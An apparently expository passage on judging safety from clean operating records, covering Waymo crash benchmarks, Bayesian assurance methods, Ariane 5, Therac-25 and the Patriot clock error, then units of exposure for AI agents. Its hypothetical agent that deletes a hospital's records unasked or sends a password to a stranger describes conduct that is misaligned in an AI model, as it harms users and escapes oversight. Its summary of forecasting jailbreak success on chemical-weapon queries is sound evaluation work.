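The 81% is close to Waymo's own 82%, although the two analyses use different human crash rates as benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS researchers' is 1.3. Waymo adds injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which federal estimates put at about a third of the total. It also gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study uses the whole urban area, including Oakland. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues find 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, compared with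 Waymo's 90%. They find only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. The choice of benchmark can therefore change the size of the estimated improvement considerably, but both analyses find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would.

The study is not completely independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. Other American companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

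### What the comparison leaves out

Koopman objects to Waymo's comparison because its cars in California drive about half their miles empty. A robotaxi that is empty for half its miles and carries one passenger for the rest averages 0.5 people on board. An ordinary taxi with the same passengers averages 1.5, because it always has a driver. Even if both crashed equally often, the robotaxi would expose only a third as many occupants to injury. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The 82% reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the improvement, but they may still exaggerate the reduction in injuries. In the IIHS study, 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone on board.

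Freeways are a larger gap in the evidence. Waymo has driven few miles on them and leaves them out of the comparison, so its record provides almost no evidence about crashes at freeway speeds, and the 95% figure does not cover freeway trips.

Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car. Police statistics treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is consistent, but it omits crashes caused without contact, which self-driving cars seem prone to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not approved to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that a driver who tried to go around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's count excludes this crash because neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

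The staff who assist the cars remotely are part of the system too. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include information about their work. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry practice, but the crash record applies only to the software with the amount of help it had at the time. If Waymo gave each worker more cars to look after, the old record might no longer be a good guide to the cars' safety.

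The record also combines every software release since driverless service began. Liu doubts such a comparison is fair, and Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo answers that dividing the data would reduce statistical power and that researchers commonly combine several versions of a safety technology. It also says it assesses each new release separately before using it. More than half of the 271.3 million miles date from after September 2025, so older software does not account for most of the total. But a company that restarted its count every quarter would have only about 50 million miles. Human drivers would average 11 serious crashes over that distance, enough to detect a large improvement, but only 1.1 fatal crashes.

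A faulty software update might not show up in injury counts, because a car can repeat a dangerous mistake many times before anyone is in its path. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Cummings suggested that a software update might be responsible, and Waymo did not directly address that suggestion.

All these calculations also treat crashes as independent, although cars with the same software can fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. In April 2026, robotaxis belonging to Apollo Go, a Chinese service with more than 118 million driverless miles, stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes. If such failures account for much of the danger, counting miles overstates the evidence, because a thousand cars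 driving through the same uneventful week provide only one week of evidence about fleet-wide failures.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

RAND's calculations use only miles and events as evidence, but developers normally have other reasons to believe a car is safe before they put it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include these reasons. This method draws the least favourable conclusion consistent with a few stated beliefs.

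In their example, the developer aims for a death rate ε that is a hundred times lower than the human rate *H*. Before the road test, an assessor believes with probability θ that the car has achieved this goal. If nobody dies during the test, the worst case is that a car which meets the goal only just meets it, and a car which misses it is barely worse than a human driver. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart. After *n* miles without a death, the odds in favour of the good car have grown by a factor of e^((*H* − ε)*n*). They have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so

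*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*H* − ε)

| Belief that the car meets the goal (θ) | Miles without a death needed to claim the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

RAND's figure of 275 million miles is almost the same as the figure for an assessor who starts with even odds. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles, because that is already the required confidence. However many miles the car drives without a death, these starting beliefs can never support a claim that it is better than the developer's goal.

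It is hard to justify 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving the car a simple safety system, such as one that stops it, that does not use machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. But Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, that nobody has yet found a way to justify enough confidence at the safety levels people want.

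They also warn against relying on disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the car. Disengagements are common enough to count, and Waymo reported 528 in 51 months of testing in California. But a falling rate may mean either that the car has improved or that drivers have come to trust it and no longer intervene when they should.

With a prior belief of 90%, the conservative formula in the 2020 paper requires 69 million miles if nobody dies during the test, about 1.6 billion after one death and 3 billion after two. Much of this increase comes from an assumption that has no effect unless someone dies. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines occasionally fail. After a death, the worst case is that a good car would have been as safe as this limit allows. A death would then have been almost impossible in a good car,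 so it is strong evidence that the car is bad. If the assessor could justify a limit of 10⁻¹² instead, the distance required after one death would fall to 0.9 billion miles.

Even without a death, a software update can increase the number of miles needed. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles and then receives new software. By the same method, an assessor who is 99% sure the new version is at least as safe needs another 19 million miles without a death, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million.

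## When the system or its use changes

A service history describes one system in one setting. If either changes, the past hours or miles may no longer be representative of future operation.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The flight was normal until both inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's position and movement, failed at the same time, according to the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996).

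The software in these systems came from Ariane 4. One of its functions aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which Ariane 4 required but Ariane 5 did not. The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The programmers had not protected this conversion against an overflow, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The second unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

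The operational profile changed when Ariane 4's software was reused on Ariane 5, so more Ariane 4 flights would not have helped predict its safety there. If Ariane 4 had flown 3,000 times without a failure, the rule of three would have put the software's failure probability at no more than 0.1% per flight. That bound would have been correct for Ariane 4, but *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that the same software had a 100% probability of destroying Ariane 5.

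One realistic test would have revealed more about the risk than all the earlier flights did. Investigators later reproduced the failure in simulation. According to btw.media, the specification had left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, and the full-system tests had used simulated outputs in place of the real units. The old flight data could also have helped if engineers had compared its range of velocities with that of the planned trajectory.

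### Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The machine's manufacturer, AECL, had reused software from earlier machines, including some routines from the Therac-20.

*The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but also had hardware interlocks. According to btw.media, the error could blow a fuse or trip a breaker on the Therac-20, while independent circuits kept the beam off. The Therac-25 replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

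The system had changed, even where the code had not. Suppose the error occurs once in 10,000 treatments and the interlocks stop all but one in 1,000 of the resulting overdoses. Patients would suffer one overdose per 10 million treatments with the interlocks and one per 10,000 without them.

Failure detection was the other weak point. A blown fuse looks like an electrical nuisance, and a record that counts only injuries omits it, so more hours of service would have made the software look even safer. Those hours would have been much more useful if someone had logged every blown fuse and looked for the cause.

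### Assuming that a change does no harm

The strict response to such cases is to discard the old record after every change, as IEC 61508 does with proven-in-use claims for a new version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think one could reasonably call this "too Draconian". Small changes can drastically reduce reliability, but they rarely do, so the old record is still somewhat relevant, though it is hard to say how much.

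Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated in a city during the winter and will now operate there in summer. They count scenarios, meaning short sequences of traffic events, and want to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Before looking at the record, the assessor holds three beliefs:

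- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the same is true in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that summer is no worse for the car than winter.

The third belief is the no-worse assumption. Conservative Bayesian inference then looks for the least favourable prior that fits all three. An earlier paper, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, shows the form it takes. With the numbers above, it has four possibilities:

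| Prior probability | Failures in winter | Failures in summer | Is the summer claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 10% | Always | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | No |
| 10% | Never | Just over 1 in 1,000 | No |

Confidence in the summer claim starts at 80%. It drops to 78% after one successful winter scenario, because that success rules out a car that always fails in winter, and the claim was true for that car. Confidence then rises as further successes count against the third possibility, reaching 82% after 1,000 winter scenarios and a maximum of about 83.5% after 2,200. It falls to 72% after 10,000 and below 5% after 50,000. By then the record fits a car that never fails in winter much better than one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and in the worst case the car that never fails in winter is the one that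 is bad in summer.

Surprisingly, the three beliefs allow good news about the car in winter to reduce confidence in it in summer. They imply only that summer is probably no worse than winter overall, not that this still holds if the car turns out to be superb in winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. The four possibilities give a similar figure, about 160. The paper's confidence levels are harder to accept, because the prior in the table is consistent with the beliefs but gives lower values than the paper's minimums. The paper reports that, after 200 clean summer scenarios, every prior consistent with the beliefs gives at least 84.4% confidence without any winter driving and at least 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. The prior in the table gives 82.7% and 84.7%.

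The 2022 paper removes the strange decline with a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement". The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse, whatever the true failure probability in winter. As the winter record grows, the worst-case confidence after *n* clean summer scenarios then approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where φ is the confidence in the no-worse assumption (here 90%), ε is 1 in 10,000 and *p* is 1 in 1,000. Before any summer driving, this equals φ. An unlimited winter record can therefore raise confidence from 80% to 90%, which would otherwise take about 900 summer scenarios. To reach 95%, the assessor needs another 830 summer scenarios, compared with 1,730 without the winter record.

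So the old record cannot make anyone more confident in the new situation than they are in the change itself. It also contributes less as experience after the change accumulates. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) finds that this is also true for claims about fault-freeness.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that even an assessor who is certain that new software is better than the old can overestimate its reliability after testing, by using beliefs about the old version, unchanged, as the prior for the new one. Suppose the old software was equally likely to fail on one demand in 100 or one in 10,000, and the new version reduces the worse figure to one in 1,000. The new version then passes 1,000 test demands. The old prior,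 though seemingly cautious, gives a 90% chance that it will pass another 1,000. The correct figure is 75%, because the test would almost certainly have exposed a failure rate of one in 100 but often misses one in 1,000.

### Justifying the assumption

When only the use changes, the argument rests on a sum. If *tᵢ* is the share of demands of type *i* and *qᵢ* is the probability of failure on that type, the overall failure probability is

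*t*₁*q*₁ + *t*₂*q*₂ + … + *tₙqₙ*

In the winter and summer example, adverse scenarios such as rain or poor visibility make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. If the car fails in one adverse scenario in 1,000 and one ordinary scenario in 10,000, its overall rate falls from 2.3 failures per 10,000 scenarios in winter to 1.8 in summer.

This works only if people know which conditions make the car more likely to fail. Suppose a kind of glare that nobody has classed as adverse occurs in 1% of scenarios in winter and 3% in summer, and the car fails in one in 50 scenarios with that glare. That adds 2 failures per 10,000 scenarios in winter and 6 in summer, which makes summer worse. Statistical methods such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) can measure how closely one mix of conditions matches another, but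 only for the conditions that someone has chosen to record, which for Ariane 5 would have had to include horizontal velocity.

The most favorable change to a system is adding an independent safety monitor. If the monitor works as intended, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed. Salako and colleagues consider it reasonable to be very confident, but not certain, that the new system is no worse, since added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe. AECL did the opposite and removed interlocks, so nobody should have assumed that its new system was no worse.

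A better development process usually produces better products, but this particular product may be unusually poor, or the old one unusually good. A better process therefore justifies only the weaker form of the assumption, under which a long record for the old system can count against the new one. Some updates are meant to improve performance, which is no reason to expect them to preserve safety.

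Bug fixes fall in between. Salako and colleagues would base the degree of doubt about a fix on how often fixes to similar systems, approved in a similar way, have reduced reliability. The Therac-25 accidents show why the developer's own opinion is a poor substitute for that record. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and claimed to have made them safer by five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner recount that the machine in Yakima, Washington, received this modification in September 1985 and injured a patient that December. AECL later added more hardware and software protection, but in January 1987 a different timing fault caused another overdose in Yakima.

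Small doubts about each release also add up. If each release has an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the one before, there is a 67% chance that this holds for 40 releases in a row. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system may move the failure probability up and down without clearly improving it. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends modelling the effect of a change directly, and warns that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs what the old data can contribute.

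### Confidence bootstrapping

A developer who cannot carry over an old record can start small and use each stage of operation to justify the next. Rushby and colleagues described airliner certification this way, and Bishop and colleagues have worked out how fast a fleet may grow. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that a clean record supports. It is a fixed multiple *k* of the record, where *k* depends on the prior belief and the required confidence.

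In one of their examples, a regulator is 80% sure that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. While the fleet is small, this is practically the same as being 80% sure that the car has no dangerous fault, because 100 cars driving 10,000 kilometres each would have only a 1% chance of an accident at that rate. The regulator wants 90% confidence that each stage will pass without an accident, so *k* is 3.

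| Stage | Cars | Clean record at the start (car-months) | Further operation it supports (car-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| After month 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the last figure covers another 4.3 months. But the record provides no evidence for the first month, when the regulator has to accept a risk of up to 20% based on the prior belief alone. The 10% limit also applies to each stage separately, and the worst-case risk of an accident over all the stages is again about 20%, which equals the regulator's initial doubt.

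Koopman objects to the method on similar grounds in the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argues that relying on accident-free testing, even combined with a belief that the system is "probably perfect", exposes other road users to undue risk, and that gradual releases of software updates have the same problem. He would instead base each expansion on the safety case. The calculation cannot settle this objection, because it takes the initial belief as given, but it does show the regulator how much risk remains given that belief.

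A growing fleet uses up its horizon quickly. Suppose the prior belief is 92% and the required confidence is 95%, which makes *k* 5. A pilot fleet of five vehicles that runs for two years accumulates 120 vehicle-months, which support another 600, enough for ten years with the same five vehicles. If a factory adds ten vehicles a month, those 600 vehicle-months last only ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon stays above 15 months. A fleet whose use doubles every year always has a horizon of about 2.6 years, however long it has run without an accident.

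All of this assumes that the vehicles and their surroundings stay the same. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold for a heavy truck in a mine, where operators avoid changes to critical functions. For cars on public roads, the method applies only for short periods between upgrades, unless the developer can show that each upgrade does no harm. A small fleet also cannot sample every place where a larger one will drive.

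### Detail in the log

Whether anyone can reuse a record also depends on what the operator wrote down. Salako and Muhammad examine this mathematically in their August 2026 study of a self-driving car's braking monitor, using invented operating data. They compare four assessors, who all start 90% sure that the monitor makes at most one error in about 9 billion decisions and want 95% confidence in a slightly looser limit.

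The assessors differ in two ways. Two have logs that give the type of each error (needless braking or a failure to brake), and two have logs that give only the number. In each pair, one assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, while the other can justify a minimum only for the total. As long as there are no errors, these differences have no effect, and all four need the same number of clean decisions. Then the monitor makes one error after about 900 billion clean decisions. To return to 95% confidence, the assessors need the following number of further clean decisions:

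| | Log gives only the number of errors | Log gives the type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rate for the total only | About 10 billion | No number is enough |
| Minimum rate for each type | About 10 billion | About 10 trillion |

A log that omits the type of each error leads to a more reassuring result than one that records it, even when every assessor uses the most cautious prior available. If needless braking is the only error a good monitor might make, one failure to brake proves that the monitor is not good. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error cannot draw that conclusion. Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that fits the total number of errors, then using the lowest result.

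They also recommend logging the software version and operating conditions with each decision, so that an assessor can select a subset such as dry daytime driving at junctions with one release. Some of this information takes work to produce. For example, when the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts must reconstruct it from the data recorded just before. The results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment.

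### New cities

Insurers face a practical version of the problem when a robotaxi company enters a city where it has no record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard insurance method that estimates each city's crash rate partly from its own experience and partly from the average of all cities. In a simplified version of the model, the weight on a city's own experience is

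*Z* = *N*τ² / (*N*τ² + 1)

where *N* is the number of crashes in the city and τ measures how much rates vary between cities. If rates typically differ by about 10%, a city with 100 crashes has a weight of one half.

Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and found that each city's own record should get a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of the estimate for even these established cities comes from elsewhere. Sharing experience across cities predicted crashes much better than estimating each city separately. The full model also accounts for differences between software versions, and for versions that do better in one city than in another.

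Jang goes further and gives similar cities more weight. A neural network learns similarity from road layouts, pedestrian numbers and land use, treating places as alike if human drivers have similar crash rates there. Four cities are too few to tell whether this helps, and Jang estimates that detecting an advantage would take about twelve. Streets that are equally dangerous for human drivers also may not be equally dangerous for software.

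The method is better suited to ordinary crashes than to very rare ones. A city with no events of a given kind has an *N* of zero, and therefore a weight of zero. If no city has had such an event, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 2.6 events per 100 million miles, based on the pooled 116 million miles, but that bound applies to the mix of cities where the cars have already driven.

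## Units of exposure for language models and AI agents

Miles are a fairly good unit of exposure for cars because a crash can happen in any mile, odometers count them, and operators plan future service in them. There is no such obvious unit for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or for AI agents, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. A developer with a clean record could count its exposure as a billion users, quadrillions of words or a dozen models, and each choice would imply a different failure rate.

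A good unit passes four tests:

- The failure could happen in any one unit.
- The units are roughly alike in risk.
- Somebody can count them.
- People can state future use in them.

The second test matters because the mix of uses can change, as it did for Ladkin's temperature sensor. Suppose that 1% of a million conversations involve an agent, and that only these can fail. If none has failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million conversations. If the share involving an agent then grows to 10%, the bound for the new mix is 30 per million, because the record contains only 10,000 conversations that involve an agent.

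### Landings and hours since restart

Flight hours are a poor unit for measuring landing gear failures. In 10,000 hours, an aircraft type on ten-hour routes makes 1,000 landings, and one on one-hour routes makes 10,000. If the gear has never failed on either type, both have the same upper bound on the failure rate per hour, but the bound per landing is 0.3% for the first and 0.03% for the second. An airline that moves the long-haul type to short routes needs the bound per landing.

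Hours misled the operators of the Patriot, an American air defence system, in a different way. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the system's clock. The computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where the radar should look next for a missile, it converted this number into a form with only 24 bits of precision. The conversion introduced a small error, which grew in proportion to the time since the last restart:

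| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a battery had been running for about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the area the radar was scanning. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Suppose the Army had a record of 1,000 eight-hour runs without a failure. A 100-hour run was bound to fail, but the rule of three, which gives at most 3 failures per 8,000 hours, would have put the chance of that below 4%. A count of runs by length would have shown immediately that none had lasted longer than eight hours.

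Two weeks before the attack, Army officials received Israeli data showing that the error caused a 20% shift after eight hours, but they assumed that other users did not run the system for so long. Four days before the attack, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so any battery that restarted often would have kept adding failure-free hours to the record. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

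### The candidates

The right unit for AI depends on the harm. Take an agent that deletes a hospital's records although nobody asked it to. For this harm, the candidates compare as follows:

| Unit | Could the harm happen in each? | Alike in risk? | Can somebody count them? | Can people state future use in them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | No, most only chat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conversations | No, many involve no tools | No | Yes, the developer | Yes |
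| Tokens | No | No | Yes | Yes, but tokens per task change |
| Tool actions | Only in some | No | Yes, the developer | Yes |
| Agent-hours | In most | Not if risk grows during a run | Partly | Yes |
| Tasks by length | In most | More so, within one length | Only with estimates | Yes |
| Model-months | Yes, if the model works as an agent | No, use differs greatly | Yes | Yes |
| Distinct models | Only if the model is capable enough | No | Yes, but there are few | Yes |
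| Opportunities | Yes, by definition | The most alike | Only by sampling | Only with a forecast of how common they will be |

Companies mostly publish the number of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion a week in September 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from figures by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion a month by October. These numbers can't be added, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people probably use both products. Both also include people who only ask questions. The hospital needs something closer to the number of people who use ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's work and coding products. That number was over 35 million a week in September, about 3% of OpenAI's weekly total, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). Even within this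 group, a person who gives an agent one task a week counts as much as one who runs several agents all day. Users are a better unit for a harm that develops in one person over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

A conversation is a useful unit of exposure because the model normally starts each one in the same state, with no trace of the others, much like a protection function that resets after every demand. The messages within a conversation depend on each other, so the whole conversation should count as one trial. The model no longer starts fresh when a product stores memories about its users, or when an agent reads files it left on a computer the day before.

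Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Rijo puts Google's figure at nearly 32 billion in October, up 40% in three months. At that pace, Google's API would process about 17 quadrillion tokens a year. However, an action such as deleting a database takes an agent many tokens, and the number of tokens per task varies. If a new model reasons for twice as long before each action, its failure rate per token halves although it is no safer.

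Tool actions are closer to the harm. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool actions from its API and had its model Claude classify each one. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only an irreversible action can cause the harm, the exposure in this sample is about 8,000 actions.

The classification is rough. Anthropic can't tell whether some of the actions were simulated, and believes that many of the most alarming ones came from safety tests. It also can't link separate API requests into sessions, so it has to judge each action alone. An agent might read a password in one action and send it to a stranger in another, and neither would look dangerous by itself. Long jobs also contribute more actions to the sample than short ones, so the 0.8% is a share of actions, not of agents.

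As with the Patriot, a total of agent-hours doesn't show how long each run lasted. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. At the January rate, a million turns would include only about 1,000 longer than 45 minutes. If agents tend to lose track of their instructions late in a long run, the other 999,000 turns provide almost no evidence about that failure.

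Elapsed time also changes for reasons unrelated to risk. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that divides its work among several helpers does the same amount in less time. Anthropic has reported in a separate study that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. This figure does not give the number of agent-hours, because an agent may sit idle or several may work at once while a person is using the tool.

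METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a person, so the measure does not change when the model gets faster. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At the time, the longest one in 1,000 Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes, but the two figures are not directly comparable because turn length measures how long the agent ran, not how difficult the work was. Sorting an agent's record by task length would show whether its clean history consists of five-minute tasks or week-long projects. Someone would have to estimate the human time for each task, or at least for a large sample.

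An opportunity is an occasion on which the model has the ability and access to cause the harm and is in a situation that could lead it to try. An agent has an opportunity to delete the hospital's records, for example, when it knows how to delete them, has permission to do so and has been told to free up disk space. Opportunities are the nearest equivalent to the demands on a reactor's protection system. For the Patriot, an opportunity to fail was an incoming missile, so thousands of hours without one included no opportunities.

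Opportunities are also the easiest unit to manipulate. An analyst has to decide which situations count as opportunities, and a broader definition produces a larger count and a lower failure rate. The analyst should therefore fix this definition, like the definition of a failure, before anyone looks at the record. The analyst should also state how many of the counted opportunities a second person, working separately, would have accepted.

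### When people cause the harm

For deliberate misuse, the exposure is the number of attempts. Conversations about recipes and homework provide no evidence about how a model responds to a request for help with a chemical weapon. If one conversation in 100,000 is such a request, a billion conversations contain 10,000 of them, and the bound on the failure rate has to be calculated from those 10,000.

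Attempts differ enormously in their chance of success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer contains the harmful information. A query that the model almost always refuses may still succeed once in a thousand tries. If *pᵢ* is the elicitation probability of query *i*, the chance that at least one of *n* queries succeeds is

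1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

Suppose that one query in 10,000 succeeds half the time and the rest never do. A test with 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of finding no successes, but 100,000 attempts by real users would produce five successes on average.

Jones and colleagues forecast risk using how close failed attempts came to succeeding, which a count of successes ignores. They take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, convert each to −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to how this score rises with the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to forecast the risk for a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the single riskiest query's probability were too low 34% of the time.

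The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. But real attackers drop what fails, repeat what works and share it with others, so their future attempts will not resemble the past ones. Ten thousand clumsy attempts are little evidence about whether one expert would succeed. The developer's count of attacks is also likely to be incomplete, because a well-disguised request looks like ordinary use and may not be recorded as an attempt, even if it succeeds.

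Ordinary use provides exposure to harms that the model can originate without being attacked, as long as that use contains opportunities for them. A developer therefore needs to count these opportunities separately from attacks. In a combined count, a large amount of innocent use could hide a high success rate among attackers.

### A billion conversations with one model

All conversations with one version of a model use the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A billion conversations are therefore a large sample of situations, but of only one model. Each conversation counts as a separate observation in an estimate of how often this model deletes data in its present use, but all billion count as a single observation in an estimate of how often the developer's training methods produce a model with a dangerous tendency.

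Situations can depend on each other too. Suppose a million conversations come from 1,000 companies, each of which gives the model its own standing instructions and has 1,000 conversations with it. Statisticians describe such a record by its effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would contain as much information:

*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the total number of conversations and *m* is the number in each group. The correlation ρ is 0 if conversations at the same company are unrelated, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together.

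| Correlation within a company (ρ) | Effective number of conversations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

The same formula shows how little evidence one model's record provides about other models. If all conversations belong to one group, the effective number of trials approaches 1/ρ as the number of conversations grows. With a correlation ρ of 0.01, a billion conversations with one model count as about 100 trials for a question about models in general. The formula was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures. ρ also can't be estimated from a record without failures, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster.

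More models would help, but successive models from one developer share much of their training data and methods, so ten releases amount to fewer than ten independent draws. They also differ in their capabilities. Model-months are also useful for measuring exposure to triggers that reach every copy at once, such as a certain date or a piece of news. For these triggers, a month of service counts as one month of exposure, even with a billion users.

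Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what happens when an assessor merely suspects dependence. Their unit is an "execution", which may be the response to a single input or to a whole sequence of inputs. In their model, *x* is the long-run probability that an execution fails, and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals *x*, executions are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts. The probability that a failure follows a success is

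(1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*)

When *x* is small, setting the chance of *n* clean executions to 5% gives

*x* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − λ)]

which is the rule of three with a smaller sample. If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and 30,000 clean executions support a bound of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. As λ approaches 1, no clean record supports any bound.

An assessor doesn't know λ, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. In one example, the assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 executions, wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000, and allows some chance that failures cluster. As failure-free executions accumulate, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls, however small the assessor's doubt about independence.

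The explanation is the least favourable case, in which software never switches between success and failure. It has about a one in 10,000 chance of failing every time, and otherwise it succeeds every time. Such software would usually produce a million clean executions, while good software that fails once in 100,000 executions would almost certainly have failed by then. Salako and Zhao give two ordinary reasons why a long clean record can be misleading. The test cases may be too easy, or whoever checks the results may be missing failures.

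Confidence does not fall if the assessor can justify some probability that the system is fault-free. If that probability is 70% and the probability that failures cluster is 10%, confidence rises towards 87.5% and stays there. Salako and Zhao consider such a justification plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning. Language models also depend on machine learning, so their developers can't justify such a probability either.

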